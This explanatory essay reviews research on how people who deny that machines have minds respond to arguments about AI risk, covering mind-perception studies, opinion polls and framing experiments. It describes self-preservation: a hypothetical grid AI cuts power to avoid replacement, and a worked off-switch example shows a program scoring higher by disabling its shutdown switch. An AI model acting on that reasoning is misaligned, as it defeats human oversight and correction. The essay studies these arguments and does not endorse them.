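# How people who deny that machines have minds respond to arguments about AI risk

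## What it means to deny machine minds, and how persuasion is measured

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will cause serious harm, ranging from wrecked infrastructure to human extinction. People who warn of it disagree about the cause. Some expect AI systems to pursue goals that nobody intended. Others worry that criminals or governments will misuse powerful systems, that systems will malfunction, or that companies will sell systems they never properly tested. Many listeners reject the idea of a machine with goals because they believe a machine cannot want anything. Some of them conclude that machines therefore cannot threaten anyone.

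The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) stated the inference plainly in *Why AI Will Save the World*: "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you," because it is not alive and will no more come alive than a toaster will. The philosopher John Searle had argued much the same in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more capable than people. Searle wrote that computers rising up and killing us by themselves is no real danger, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on AI risk, quoted that passage in its reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). The Brooks in the title is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who called AI a tool and not a threat.

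The inference needs two premises: that machines have no wants, and that only a thing with wants can be dangerous on its own. Critics can dispute the second without disputing the first. In a reply to Brooks that MIRI reprints, the computer scientist Stuart Russell set consciousness aside and said his worry was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of a badly chosen objective.

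A person can deny that machines have minds without being a risk sceptic, someone who thinks the danger from AI is small or overstated. They might be sure that AI feels and wants nothing but still expect a terrorist to do terrible things with it. Andreessen discusses whether AI will lead people to do bad things under a separate heading. A person can also believe that chatbots have intentions but are harmless.

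### Three denials

The statement "AI has no mind" can express at least three claims. One is that AI is not sentient and cannot feel pleasure or pain. Another is that today's systems only carry out instructions and have no intentions. The most sweeping is that no machine, however advanced, could ever have goals of its own.

People combine these in different ways. Someone may think that a chess program aims at checkmate but feels nothing. Brooks denied that machines have intentions now but left the future slightly open. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, thirty years might bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard." Andreessen and Searle also deny that machines will have goals in the future, and Searle infers this from their lack of feelings. He grants that a computer without consciousness can fly aircraft and win at chess, but he argues that fear of a malicious machine makes sense only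 if the malice is real, and that real malice requires consciousness.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts for the sake of argument that computers have no real desires, then asks what follows for their behaviour. His example is a chess program that tunes itself by playing against itself and may come to favour positions with both rooks on the same file, though no programmer told it to. Häggström suggests that if this is not a real desire, we can call it a "z-desire", and the program will still make the same moves. A follower of Searle could therefore say that the program has no goals and still predict its every move as well as an engineer who says that it does. Asked in a survey whether AI has goals, that person would answer "yes" or "no" depending on how they interpreted "goals".

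### How psychologists measure perceived minds

Psychologists use the term mind perception for how far people see something as able to think, plan, want or feel. It describes the perceiver's view, whether or not the thing has a mind.

The usual framework for how people perceive minds comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The researchers showed website visitors 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot with an expressive face. Visitors compared the characters in pairs on one of 18 mental capacities, such as which was more capable of feeling pain. The researchers found two clusters of capacities that rose and fell together across the characters. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency, the capacity to do, included self-control, memory and planning. Respondents gave God a great deal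 of agency and little experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot as falling between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and about level with the dead woman on experience.

That result is the main reason to treat the denials separately, though it is easy to read too much into it. The scores are relative, so Kismet's middling score for agency shows how it compared with the other characters, not that respondents believed it could plan. The 2,040 respondents were volunteers with an average age of 30. Other psychologists have sorted the same kind of judgments into one or three dimensions.

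The supplementary tables of the 2007 study help interpret the sentence "AI doesn't want." Gray and colleagues calculated how closely each capacity tracked each dimension, where 1 would be a perfect match. Planning, described to respondents as making plans and working toward a goal, scored 0.82 on agency and 0.55 on experience. Desire, described as longing or hoping for things, scored 0.64 on agency and 0.76 on experience. The verb "want" can refer to either, so a person who says that AI wants nothing may mean that it does not long for anything or that it does not work toward anything. Only the second meaning bears on whether AI could shut down a power station in pursuit of a target.

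Theriault and Young (2014) liken perceived agency to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, the habit of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. People do this with thermostats. A respondent who gives a chatbot 40 out of 100 for planning may be describing how it behaves, with no view about what goes on inside it.

Researchers now often measure both dimensions with four short questions. Two are about how far an entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control; the other two are about pain and pleasure. Ladak and colleagues used these questions to have 975 US adults rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Participants rated every AI system above inanimate objects on agency, and the highest, a program called Cicero that plays the board game Diplomacy, was about level with a chicken. They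 rated ChatGPT no higher than a rock on pleasure and pain. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, used the same questions about the chatbots that participants themselves use. The questions measure denial of feelings well and denial of present intentions roughly. They do not measure denial of future goals, since they are about AI as it is now.

What people say about machine minds may also differ from how they react to machines. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites experiments in which most indirect signs that people were treating a machine as having a mind did not match what they said when asked directly.

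Whether sentience or autonomy makes a machine more frightening depends on whether fright means unease or an expectation of harm. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, described a supercomputer to 45 people and measured their unease on a five-point scale. The version that could feel hunger and fear scored 3.27, while the version that could plan and act independently scored 1.36, hardly more than an ordinary powerful computer. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four larger experiments with a total of 2,702 people. They found that autonomy, the capacity to act and choose goals without direction from others, raised the sense of threat more than sentience did.

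In their first experiment, participants read about an invented assistant named Corion. Those who read that it set its own goals also rated it about 30 points higher out of 100 on sentience than those who read that it could not act independently, although neither text attributed feelings to it. A speaker who describes only what a system does may therefore seem to be claiming that it has feelings, which many in the audience reject.

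### One blackout, four causes

A framing is a message's account of what caused a harm. Suppose an AI system that balances supply and demand on a regional power grid shuts the grid down one January night. Hospitals switch to generators, some fail, and people die. Four speakers could explain the deaths in four ways.

The first speaker says that the utility trained the system to keep equipment faults to a minimum. In this account, the system found out that engineers meant to replace it in the morning, calculated that faults would rise under its successor, and cut the power to the control centre to prevent this. The story uses the agency framing, in which harm comes from AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. (Here "agency" names a type of argument, though the word overlaps with the psychologists' dimension.) Systems in such stories typically try to stay switched on because of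 instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means.

Another speaker says that an extortion gang stole an engineer's password and told the system to open the breakers at two in the morning, which it did. This is the misuse framing, in which the harm comes from people who use AI to hurt or dominate others.

In the accident framing, harm results from errors, faulty instructions or interacting failures that nobody intended. For example, an iced-up sensor falsely registers a surge, the system disconnects a district to protect the lines, and a neighbouring utility's software responds to the sudden drop by disconnecting more.

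The last speaker is less interested in the night itself than in the institutions involved. The vendor's own tests had shown that the system was unreliable in extreme cold, the sales department had a deadline, and the regulator had two inspectors for the whole country. Afterwards each blamed the others. The institutional framing attributes the harm to companies and governments that fail to restrain, test or answer for AI.

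Only the agency story requires the listener to accept that the machine has goals. The system has to select actions because they lead to an outcome, but it does not have to care about the outcome. Someone who denies only that AI feels can therefore consistently accept all four stories. Someone who denies that AI has intentions now can accept the agency story if it is set in the future. Someone who denies that any machine could ever have goals has to reject the agency story but can still accept the other three.

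Someone who denies that machines have minds can still make sense of the agency story by retelling it as an accident, in which engineers wrote down the wrong objective and a program carried it out to the letter. Russell comes close to this when he compares such systems to the genie in the lamp, who delivers exactly what you ask for and not what you want. A researcher who compares the agency and accident framings therefore has to decide which one a badly specified objective belongs to. The institutional framing is also hard to separate because it can be added to any of the others. In the example of the engineer's password, somebody also failed to protect the password.

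### What a message can change

Whether a message works depends on the outcome being measured, and studies of AI messages measure at least four. Belief is how likely people think the harm is. Concern is how much it worries them. Policy support is whether they favour, say, a law requiring independent tests before AI runs a power grid. Willingness to act covers petitions, donations, letters and votes. People can easily state an intention without acting on it, so some researchers measure behaviour. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation, and included signatures on Change.org petitions among their measures.

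These outcomes do not always occur together. Someone may think AI-caused blackouts are likely but not worry about them, because the power comes back. Someone else may worry but oppose the law because they distrust the regulator. People who think AI is unreliable and has no mind may be the law's strongest supporters.

Experiments also find that people's views of AI can shift with little detectable change in their support for policy. The description of an autonomous Corion made participants see AI as more harmful, by 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), but Pauketat and colleagues found no significant change in support for bans on advanced AI. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes how the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to read that job-threatening AI would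 arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. ScienceBlog reported that participants expected automation slightly sooner, but their support for policy responses barely changed.

Feeling closer to a danger does not reliably change people's policy attitudes either. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people co-wrote stories with an AI system about how a danger would unfold in their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story, co-writing made cuts to science funding feel 0.36 standard deviations closer and cyberattacks on satellites 0.38. Policy attitudes shifted by 0.16 on science funding and 0.54 on satellites. The researchers had expected a larger shift on satellites, a less polarised subject. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the issue beforehand.

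The largest comparison comes from climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making the problem feel closer increased belief the most, by 2.3 percent. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6 percent, and provoking negative emotion increased willingness to share information the most, by 12.1 percent. Nothing increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several of the messages reduced it. The effects were largely limited to people who were not already climate sceptics. That is discouraging, but the parallel is loose, because a climate sceptic doubts the harm itself, while someone who denies machine minds may doubt only one way it could happen.

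All of these experiments concern the public at large. None of them reported separately on people who deny machine minds.

### What each method can show

A poll of a representative sample shows how many people give a certain answer on a certain date, and repeating it shows a trend. It does not show what would change their minds, and it cannot establish cause and effect. If people who deny machine minds worry less about AI, the denial may calm them, or people who were never worried may find the denial convenient.

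In a forced choice, respondents pick between two statements, for instance that the greater danger is AI acting on its own or that it is people misusing AI. This stops them from agreeing with every statement and shows which danger they rank higher, but not by how much. Someone who thinks both dangers are trivial still has to choose one, and can give the same answer as someone who is very worried about it.

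MaxDiff extends the idea to a longer list. People repeatedly see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling, until the analyst can rank the whole set. This identifies weak messages efficiently and avoids the problem of some people rating everything 8 out of 10. But the ranking is relative, so a poor message can come first if the others are worse. People are also reporting which messages seem compelling to them, and someone can find an argument compelling without changing their mind.

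In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they watch a speech or an advertisement, so researchers can see which phrases lower their approval. If approval drops at the words "the AI decided," a campaigner can identify a problem with the wording that a poll would have missed. The groups are small, though, and the dial records only momentary approval, which may fade soon afterwards.

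Only a randomised message test can show that a message caused a change. It assigns people by chance to different messages and compares their later answers, so differences larger than chance would produce come from the messages. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of articles about AI on US participants, one with human-like wording ("how they think") and one without. With both kinds of AI system pooled, the evidence favoured little or no difference on every outcome except one, which was inconclusive. The comparison is clean, but it covers only one sitting, and a lifetime of reading headlines might have a larger effect.

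Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterward, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether the user or the developer is responsible for harm hardly changed, and the result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. This part of the study compared the same people before and after reading, without using a control group in the calculation. The questions about safety testing also differed between the two surveys, which may explain some of the drop in faith.

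A test of what persuades people who deny machine minds would have to ask about machine minds before anyone reads a message, because the Corion experiments show that a description can change the answer. It would also need a large sample. If a thousand people were divided equally among the four accounts of the blackout, and a third of them denied that AI could ever have goals, about 83 of these deniers would read each message. The difference between any two messages would then have a margin of error of about ±0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of Corion's autonomy on perceived harm. Cutting the margin to ±0.1 would take about nine thousand participants.

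## How many people deny AI a mind, and whether denial lowers concern

### How many people hold each denial

In early September 2025, Verasight asked Americans whether their main AI assistant has intentions. According to its report, *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 47 percent said that it probably or definitely does not, 37 percent said that it probably or definitely does, and 16 percent were not sure. Verasight surveyed 1,519 adults but reports this question for only 353 of them, so each figure has a margin of error of 6.8 points. The 10-point gap between "no" and "yes" has a margin of about 12 points, so the two groups could be the same size.

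Opinion may also have changed since then, because people are quickly becoming familiar with these systems. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that 44 percent of adults had heard a lot about chatbots by February 2026, up from 28 percent in August 2024.

About as many people deny that AI feels anything, but far fewer affirm it. The Sentience Institute has run its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from the wave of November and December 2024. In a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults, 45 percent said that no existing AI is sentient, 17 percent said that some AI is, and 38 percent were unsure. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 seems to have made little difference. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues,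 2024) reports 42.2 percent "no", 18.8 percent "yes" and 39 percent unsure from the 2021 and 2023 surveys.

Many people who deny that ChatGPT has feelings do not rule them out for every future machine. In the 2024 wave, 25 percent said that AI could never be sentient, 35 percent that it could, and 40 percent were unsure. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers for probabilities instead of a yes or no. It defined "subjective experience" as perceiving and feeling from a first-person point of view. The median member of the public gave a 5 percent chance that some AI system already had it, 30 percent that one would by 2034, and 60 percent by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1, 25 and 70 percent. The median estimate of the chance that AI would never have subjective experience was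 25 percent among the public and 10 percent among researchers.

In the 2023 AIMS survey, participants rated large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, at 41.6 out of 100 on average for deciding their own goals and 42.8 for having their own motivations. These averages don't show how many people deny that the models have goals or motivations, because they could come from most people giving middling ratings or from a public divided between firm believers and firm deniers.

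None of these polls asked the public whether a machine could ever have goals. Andreessen and Searle rely on the claim that it couldn't, and the best figure for how many people agree comes from a small survey of AI experts, discussed below.

### Whether deniers worry less

Most Americans are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found 38 percent of adults very concerned about this, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned, and 11 percent not concerned at all.

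Suppose for a moment that 47 percent of adults deny that AI has intentions and 73 percent are concerned about survival. Together the two groups come to 120 percent of the population, so at least 20 percent of adults must belong to both. With D for deniers and C for the concerned:

P(D and C) ≥ P(D) + P(C) − 1 = 0.47 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.20

The overlap between people who deny AI a mind and people who are concerned could be as large as 47 percent, if every denier is concerned. If the two attitudes were unrelated, it would be about 34 percent.

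The range is too wide to show whether denial lowers concern. If the overlap were 20 percent, 43 percent of deniers would be concerned, compared with 100 percent of everyone else, which would suggest that denial greatly lowers concern. If the overlap were 47 percent, all deniers would be concerned, compared with about half of everyone else, which would suggest that denial raises concern.

The calculation is also only an illustration, because it combines two polls that are not directly comparable. They had different respondents and took place about a year apart, and Quinnipiac published its results after warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news. One question was about the assistant a person uses now, and the other was about future systems. People also differ in what they picture when they hear "AI systems". When Pew Research Center asked what technology first came to mind, 29 percent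 named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction.

The minimum overlap is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. It would fall to 13 percent if the true share of deniers were 40 percent, near the bottom of Verasight's margin of error. If only the "very concerned" counted as concerned, the two groups would total 85 percent and might not overlap.

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) is a better test because it put both questions to the same people, 1,099 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2023. Contrary to what Andreessen's argument would suggest, people who credited language models with less of a mind saw AI, on average, as more threatening and were more in favor of banning advanced forms of it.

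The researchers' index of perceived mind has a problem, though, because it averages 14 capacities, including being friendly with humans, upholding human values and "maintaining human-safe goals". A person who thinks that ChatGPT is friendly and safe will naturally be less afraid of it. In people's answers, deciding one's own goals, having one's own motivations and seeking power formed a separate cluster. That cluster is the one that matters for the agency framing, but the researchers give the correlation with threat only for the whole index. People who credit AI with goals and power-seeking may well be more afraid than average, and the friendly items could be hiding this. Somebody could check using the data, which the Sentience Institute has published.

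The researchers also point out that the influence could run in either direction. Fear may make people less willing to see a mind in a machine.

A poll from autumn 2025 gives a rough indication that people can deny that AI has feelings and still worry seriously about it. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster Bryson Gillette gave 2,000 US adults a 16-item quiz on what AI can already do. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published the results. The right answers included that AI cannot experience genuine emotions but can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Many respondents got the item on emotions right, just under half were right about deception, and fewer still were right about shutdown. Among the top quarter of scorers, 79 percent called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with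 48 percent of the lowest scorers.

High scorers, then, tended to doubt that AI has feelings but to think it could cause harm. But the score combines all 16 items, so it cannot isolate the people who deny that AI has feelings. Before asking about risks, Bryson Gillette also told respondents that expert-level AI "can independently pursue complex goals", so anyone who thinks that impossible had to answer about a machine they do not believe in. People who described themselves as advanced or expert in AI had views closer to those of the low scorers, which makes it hard to say that knowledge in general increases worry.

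Other findings suggest that denying sentience does calm some people. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and only 14 percent disagreed. AI researchers were less sure, with 46 percent agreeing and 25 percent disagreeing. Most of the public also believed that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no such majority among the researchers for any task on the list. Someone who thinks that high performance requires feeling, and that machines will never feel, has a reason to expect machines to stay fairly harmless. Unlike Searle's reason, which is about malice, this one is about what machines can do, so it can be answered differently, by showing the person what unfeeling machines can already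 do.

Denial also went with lower concern when the 2024 AIMS wave's national sample was compared with a second sample, of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Sixty-four percent of the Prolific sample said that no existing AI is sentient, compared with 45 percent of the national sample, and their average score for perceived threat was lower, at 4.47 out of 7 compared with 4.72. However, the Prolific participants were also more liberal, more educated and far more used to AI, and a difference between two samples does not show that the deniers within either one were less worried than the others.

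This evidence does not clearly show whether denying AI a mind lowers concern among the general public. People who think a machine with feelings would be more dangerous may be reassured by believing that machines cannot feel. But in the only survey here that measured perceived minds and perceived threat in the same people, those who saw less of a mind in AI tended to see more threat, though the survey used an index that partly measures trust.

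### AI experts who expect only tools

The clearest evidence about people who deny that machines will have goals comes from AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied why some experts consider an AI catastrophe nearly certain and others nearly impossible. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to such a catastrophe.) Field turned common objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers into nine statements and asked people to rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale.

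Thirty-seven percent agreed with the statement that "future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives." The average response was 3.06, almost exactly neutral. People in industry averaged 3.50, academics 3.09 and AI safety researchers 2.57. Fifty-one percent agreed with a nearly opposite statement, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.

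These percentages are weak evidence about AI experts in general. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and 111 (10 percent) responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field was also taking part in. People interested in AI risk may have been more willing to answer than committed sceptics. The survey is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how common each one is, though a skewed sample can distort both.

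Experts who expected AI to be only a tool also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Field calls this cluster the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with an "uncontrollable agent" view. The threshold for showing a link between two beliefs was a correlation of 0.25, which is modest. At that level, one answer would account for about 6 percent of the variation in the other, so many people can hold one belief without the other.

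Seventy-seven percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 37 percent expected AI to be only a tool, without goals of its own. Those figures add up to 114 percent, so at least 14 percent of the sample held both views. That is at least 38 percent of the experts who expected only tools. This calculation is more reliable than the one for the two opinion polls, because the same people answered both questions in one sitting.

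The survey does not show what kind of catastrophe they had in mind. When Field asked about misconceptions, one expert wrote that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the more pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and a person could easily hold both opinions.

Views on AI welfare had much less to do with views on risk. Fifty-seven percent agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare we should care about. According to Field, this belief hardly correlated with the others. In this sample, then, knowing whether an expert expects AI to have goals would help more in guessing whether they think AI is dangerous than knowing whether they think AI could have a welfare of its own. This is a good reason to treat denying that AI can have goals separately from denying that it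 can have welfare, although the welfare result comes from responses to a mildly worded statement that many kinds of people could accept. Field describes support for that statement as similar across professions, but safety researchers averaged 4.29 on it and the other two groups about 3.2 to 3.3.

Field thinks unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, which does not fit the results.) Among those who knew the idea, 29 percent expected AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But 21 percent of 111 is about 23 people, so the gap is about three people. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking risk overstated was weak (−0.23) and may come partly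 from the safety researchers, who learn the vocabulary at work. Worried people may also seek out the literature, in which case teaching sceptics the vocabulary would change little.

Field did test whether reading helps. Participants rated the nine statements, read a text assigned by chance, and rated the statements again. The texts were:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell sets out the fear that AI will pursue the wrong objective
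- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it avoids the subject of human extinction

Readers' opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The dramatic scenario moved opinion about as much as the magazine article did. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible of the four texts, but it did not measurably change their minds.

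Field suggests that the experts had settled worldviews and may have been defensive about them. That could be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the effects of two texts would have to differ by roughly 0.6 standard deviations before the difference could be distinguished from chance, and few short readings have an effect that large. Field also did not report separate results for the experts who expected AI systems to be only tools. They may have been the hardest to persuade, or they may have been persuaded a little while others moved in the opposite direction.

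### Experiments with a machine that has goals

Field's participants read arguments, but those in the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues read only a description of a machine called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, abandoned its assigned calculations, and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. In the version without autonomy, it stayed off until somebody turned it on. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze.

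The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, and about a quarter of their participants read about a machine that chose its own goals and felt nothing. This condition is close to the case that worries Russell, and it is the most relevant one for people who deny that machines have feelings. All participants then rated statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people," along with statements in favour of bans.

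The table shows effects in standard deviations, but for the last two experiments Pauketat and colleagues report the share of the variation in answers that each description explained. For autonomy and perceived harm, that share was 1 percent and then 0.3 percent, or about 0.24 and 0.11 standard deviations.

| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
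|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | no clear effect | not varied | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | not varied | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Autonomy made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that tested it, but the effect was smallest in the largest one. Sentience raised perceived harm when it was the only trait described, but not when the text also specified whether Corion was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suspect that people assume a feeling machine also acts on its own, and that this assumption is what alarms them.

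The result for the autonomous but unfeeling Corion is weaker than it might appear from the table, because the autonomy columns pool everyone who read about an autonomous machine, including those who read that it also had feelings. In the third experiment, people who read about the unfeeling, goal-setting version saw somewhat more harm than people who read about a Corion with neither quality, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067, where the usual threshold is 0.05). In the fourth experiment, which had about twice as many people, no two versions differed significantly on harm. But there was no sign in either experiment that autonomy alarms people more when the machine also has feelings. A goal-setting machine without feelings probably does make people slightly more uneasy about AI, by an amount that these samples were barely large enough to detect.

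The lack of effect on support for bans also needs careful interpretation, because none of the questions was about banning autonomous AI. They asked about banning sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans, and the third item in the similar set used in the AIMS survey is about robot-human hybrids. A participant alarmed by Corion might have wanted a law against machines that choose their own goals, but had no chance to say so.

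The experiments rule out a large effect on policy views, but they could have missed a small one. People who thought AI more harmful tended to support the bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If the rise of 0.28 in perceived harm in the first experiment had carried over to bans at that rate, support would have gone up by about 0.14, which is within the margin of error of about ±0.25 for 254 participants.

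The true effect on policy could plausibly be close to zero. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who had less trust in AI companies and in the technology wanted more regulation, and that trust in the government's power to regulate was also linked to support for regulation. Reading about one machine's interest in the weather doesn't give people a reason to trust a company less.

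The experiments cannot show that an argument would persuade someone who denies that machines have goals. The researchers told participants that Corion had goals, and participants accepted this, rating the autonomous version at 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the other version at 12. But people accept premises in a story that they would reject in an argument. A reader can accept that Corion stopped doing sums to study the wind, feel a little more nervous about AI, and still believe that no real computer will ever do anything similar.

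The evidence therefore concerns the general public, although many participants probably denied that existing AI has feelings. All four experiments recruited from Prolific, where nearly two thirds of people denied this in 2024. In the first two, the researchers asked participants whether they believed that AI can have a soul and how readily they saw minds in things such as trees. Adjusting for the answers changed the results little, but the researchers did not report whether the people least inclined to see minds reacted differently from the rest.

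### The reasons sceptics gave in 2023

Another way to find out whether denial lowers concern is to ask unconcerned people for their reasons. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement, signed by many prominent scientists, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In one survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. For a follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the group recruited 1,101 new respondents through Prolific, asked them whether they agreed and why, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories. An explanation could fall into more than one category.

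The most common reason, given by 36 percent, was that other problems matter more, and climate change came up often. Another 23.4 percent said that AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6 percent said that it was not a threat yet. A further 8.8 percent said that AI would stay under human control, and the same share said that it brings benefits.

Only 5 percent, or about 17 people, said that AI was not capable of causing harm because it was not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough. Some of them thought computers were not clever enough, which is different from arguing that machines cannot want anything. One person came very close to Searle's argument, writing that AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over "because they don't experience actual emotion." Another respondent did not understand "why AI would want us to be extinct," but the researchers counted that answer separately, under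 comments about AI having no body.

A broader count would include the people who said that AI is under our control. Several of them seem to have meant that AI has no goals of its own, such as the one who wrote that it "will only do as programed." Others in the group meant only that governments could regulate it. Adding the whole group would bring the total to at most 13.8 percent of those who disagreed.

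The wording of the statement probably lowered the figure, because it invites a comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, which many respondents made. The researchers also coded only what people wrote, so someone who simply wrote that AI would not cause extinction may have been thinking, without saying so, that machines have no motives. Rethink Priorities also warns that stated reasons can be rationalisations. These answers date from a time when most people knew AI as a chatbot that made things up, and one respondent cited Siri's unreliable dictation as evidence.

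Even so, far more people deny that machines have feelings than cite that denial as a reason. Most Prolific users in the 2024 AIMS survey said that no existing AI is sentient, and many of the 342 probably thought so too, but hardly any of them gave it as their reason for rejecting the statement. They were much more likely to say that they had other things to worry about, and an argument about whether machines can have goals would not have addressed that concern.

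## Arguments that AI will pursue goals of its own

The agency framing does not depend on machines having feelings, and its defenders have spent years looking for wording that makes this clear. The argument starts with a program that predicts how far each possible action would advance some target and takes the action that would advance it most. Many targets are easier to reach if the program stays on, so if it can foresee its own shutdown and do something about it, preventing the shutdown may advance the target more than allowing it. The same argument, known as instrumental convergence, applies to acquiring money, computing power and access to other machines, which help with almost any task.

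As with the blackout story, a listener who denies only that machines have feelings can accept every step of the argument. Even a listener who denies that machines can have goals can still ask what the software will do.

### The off switch in numbers

Suppose a delivery firm gives a program an overnight job, rerouting a thousand late parcels. If the program runs until morning, it finishes the job with probability 0.9. There is a 20 percent chance that an engineer shuts it down first, and then the job fails. The program scores 1 for a finished job and 0 for an unfinished one. It can leave the off switch working or disable it, and the expected scores are:

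Switch working: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Switch disabled: 1 × 0.9 = 0.90

A program that picks the higher number disables the switch. The gain of 0.18 is the chance of shutdown multiplied by the chance of success. It is smaller if shutdown is unlikely or the job is nearly hopeless, but it is zero only if one of those chances is zero. The calculation would be the same for a program that folds proteins or books flights.

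The example assumes that the program includes disabling its own switch among the actions it compares, and that it predicts what would follow. A program that chooses only among delivery routes can't do this, however good it is at choosing them. The example also assumes that the score includes no penalty for disabling the switch. A penalty of more than 0.18 would reverse the choice.

So the arithmetic shows that staying on would be useful to such a program, but not that real systems will try to stay on. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* uses a similar distinction, borrowed from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, between the thesis that power would help with a wide range of goals and the further thesis that highly capable agents will seek it. Many critics accept the first thesis and reject the second.

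### From chess robots to "wanting"

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should keep itself from being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off. By the same reasoning, it should get more resources, resist changes to its goal, copy itself and improve its own algorithms. He allowed exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off. He also thought the logic applied to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, insect hives and bacteria.

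Omohundro addresses his sentence to "you". This makes the logic easy to follow, since anyone can imagine wanting to play chess, but it also puts a person in the robot's place. He reports that some listeners stood up and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that he was anthropomorphising, or that his point held only for evolved or emotional systems. His nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it. These are one speaker's anecdotes, and he probably remembers the angriest reactions best. Still, the objection about emotional systems is what we would expect from someone who is sure that machines feel nothing.

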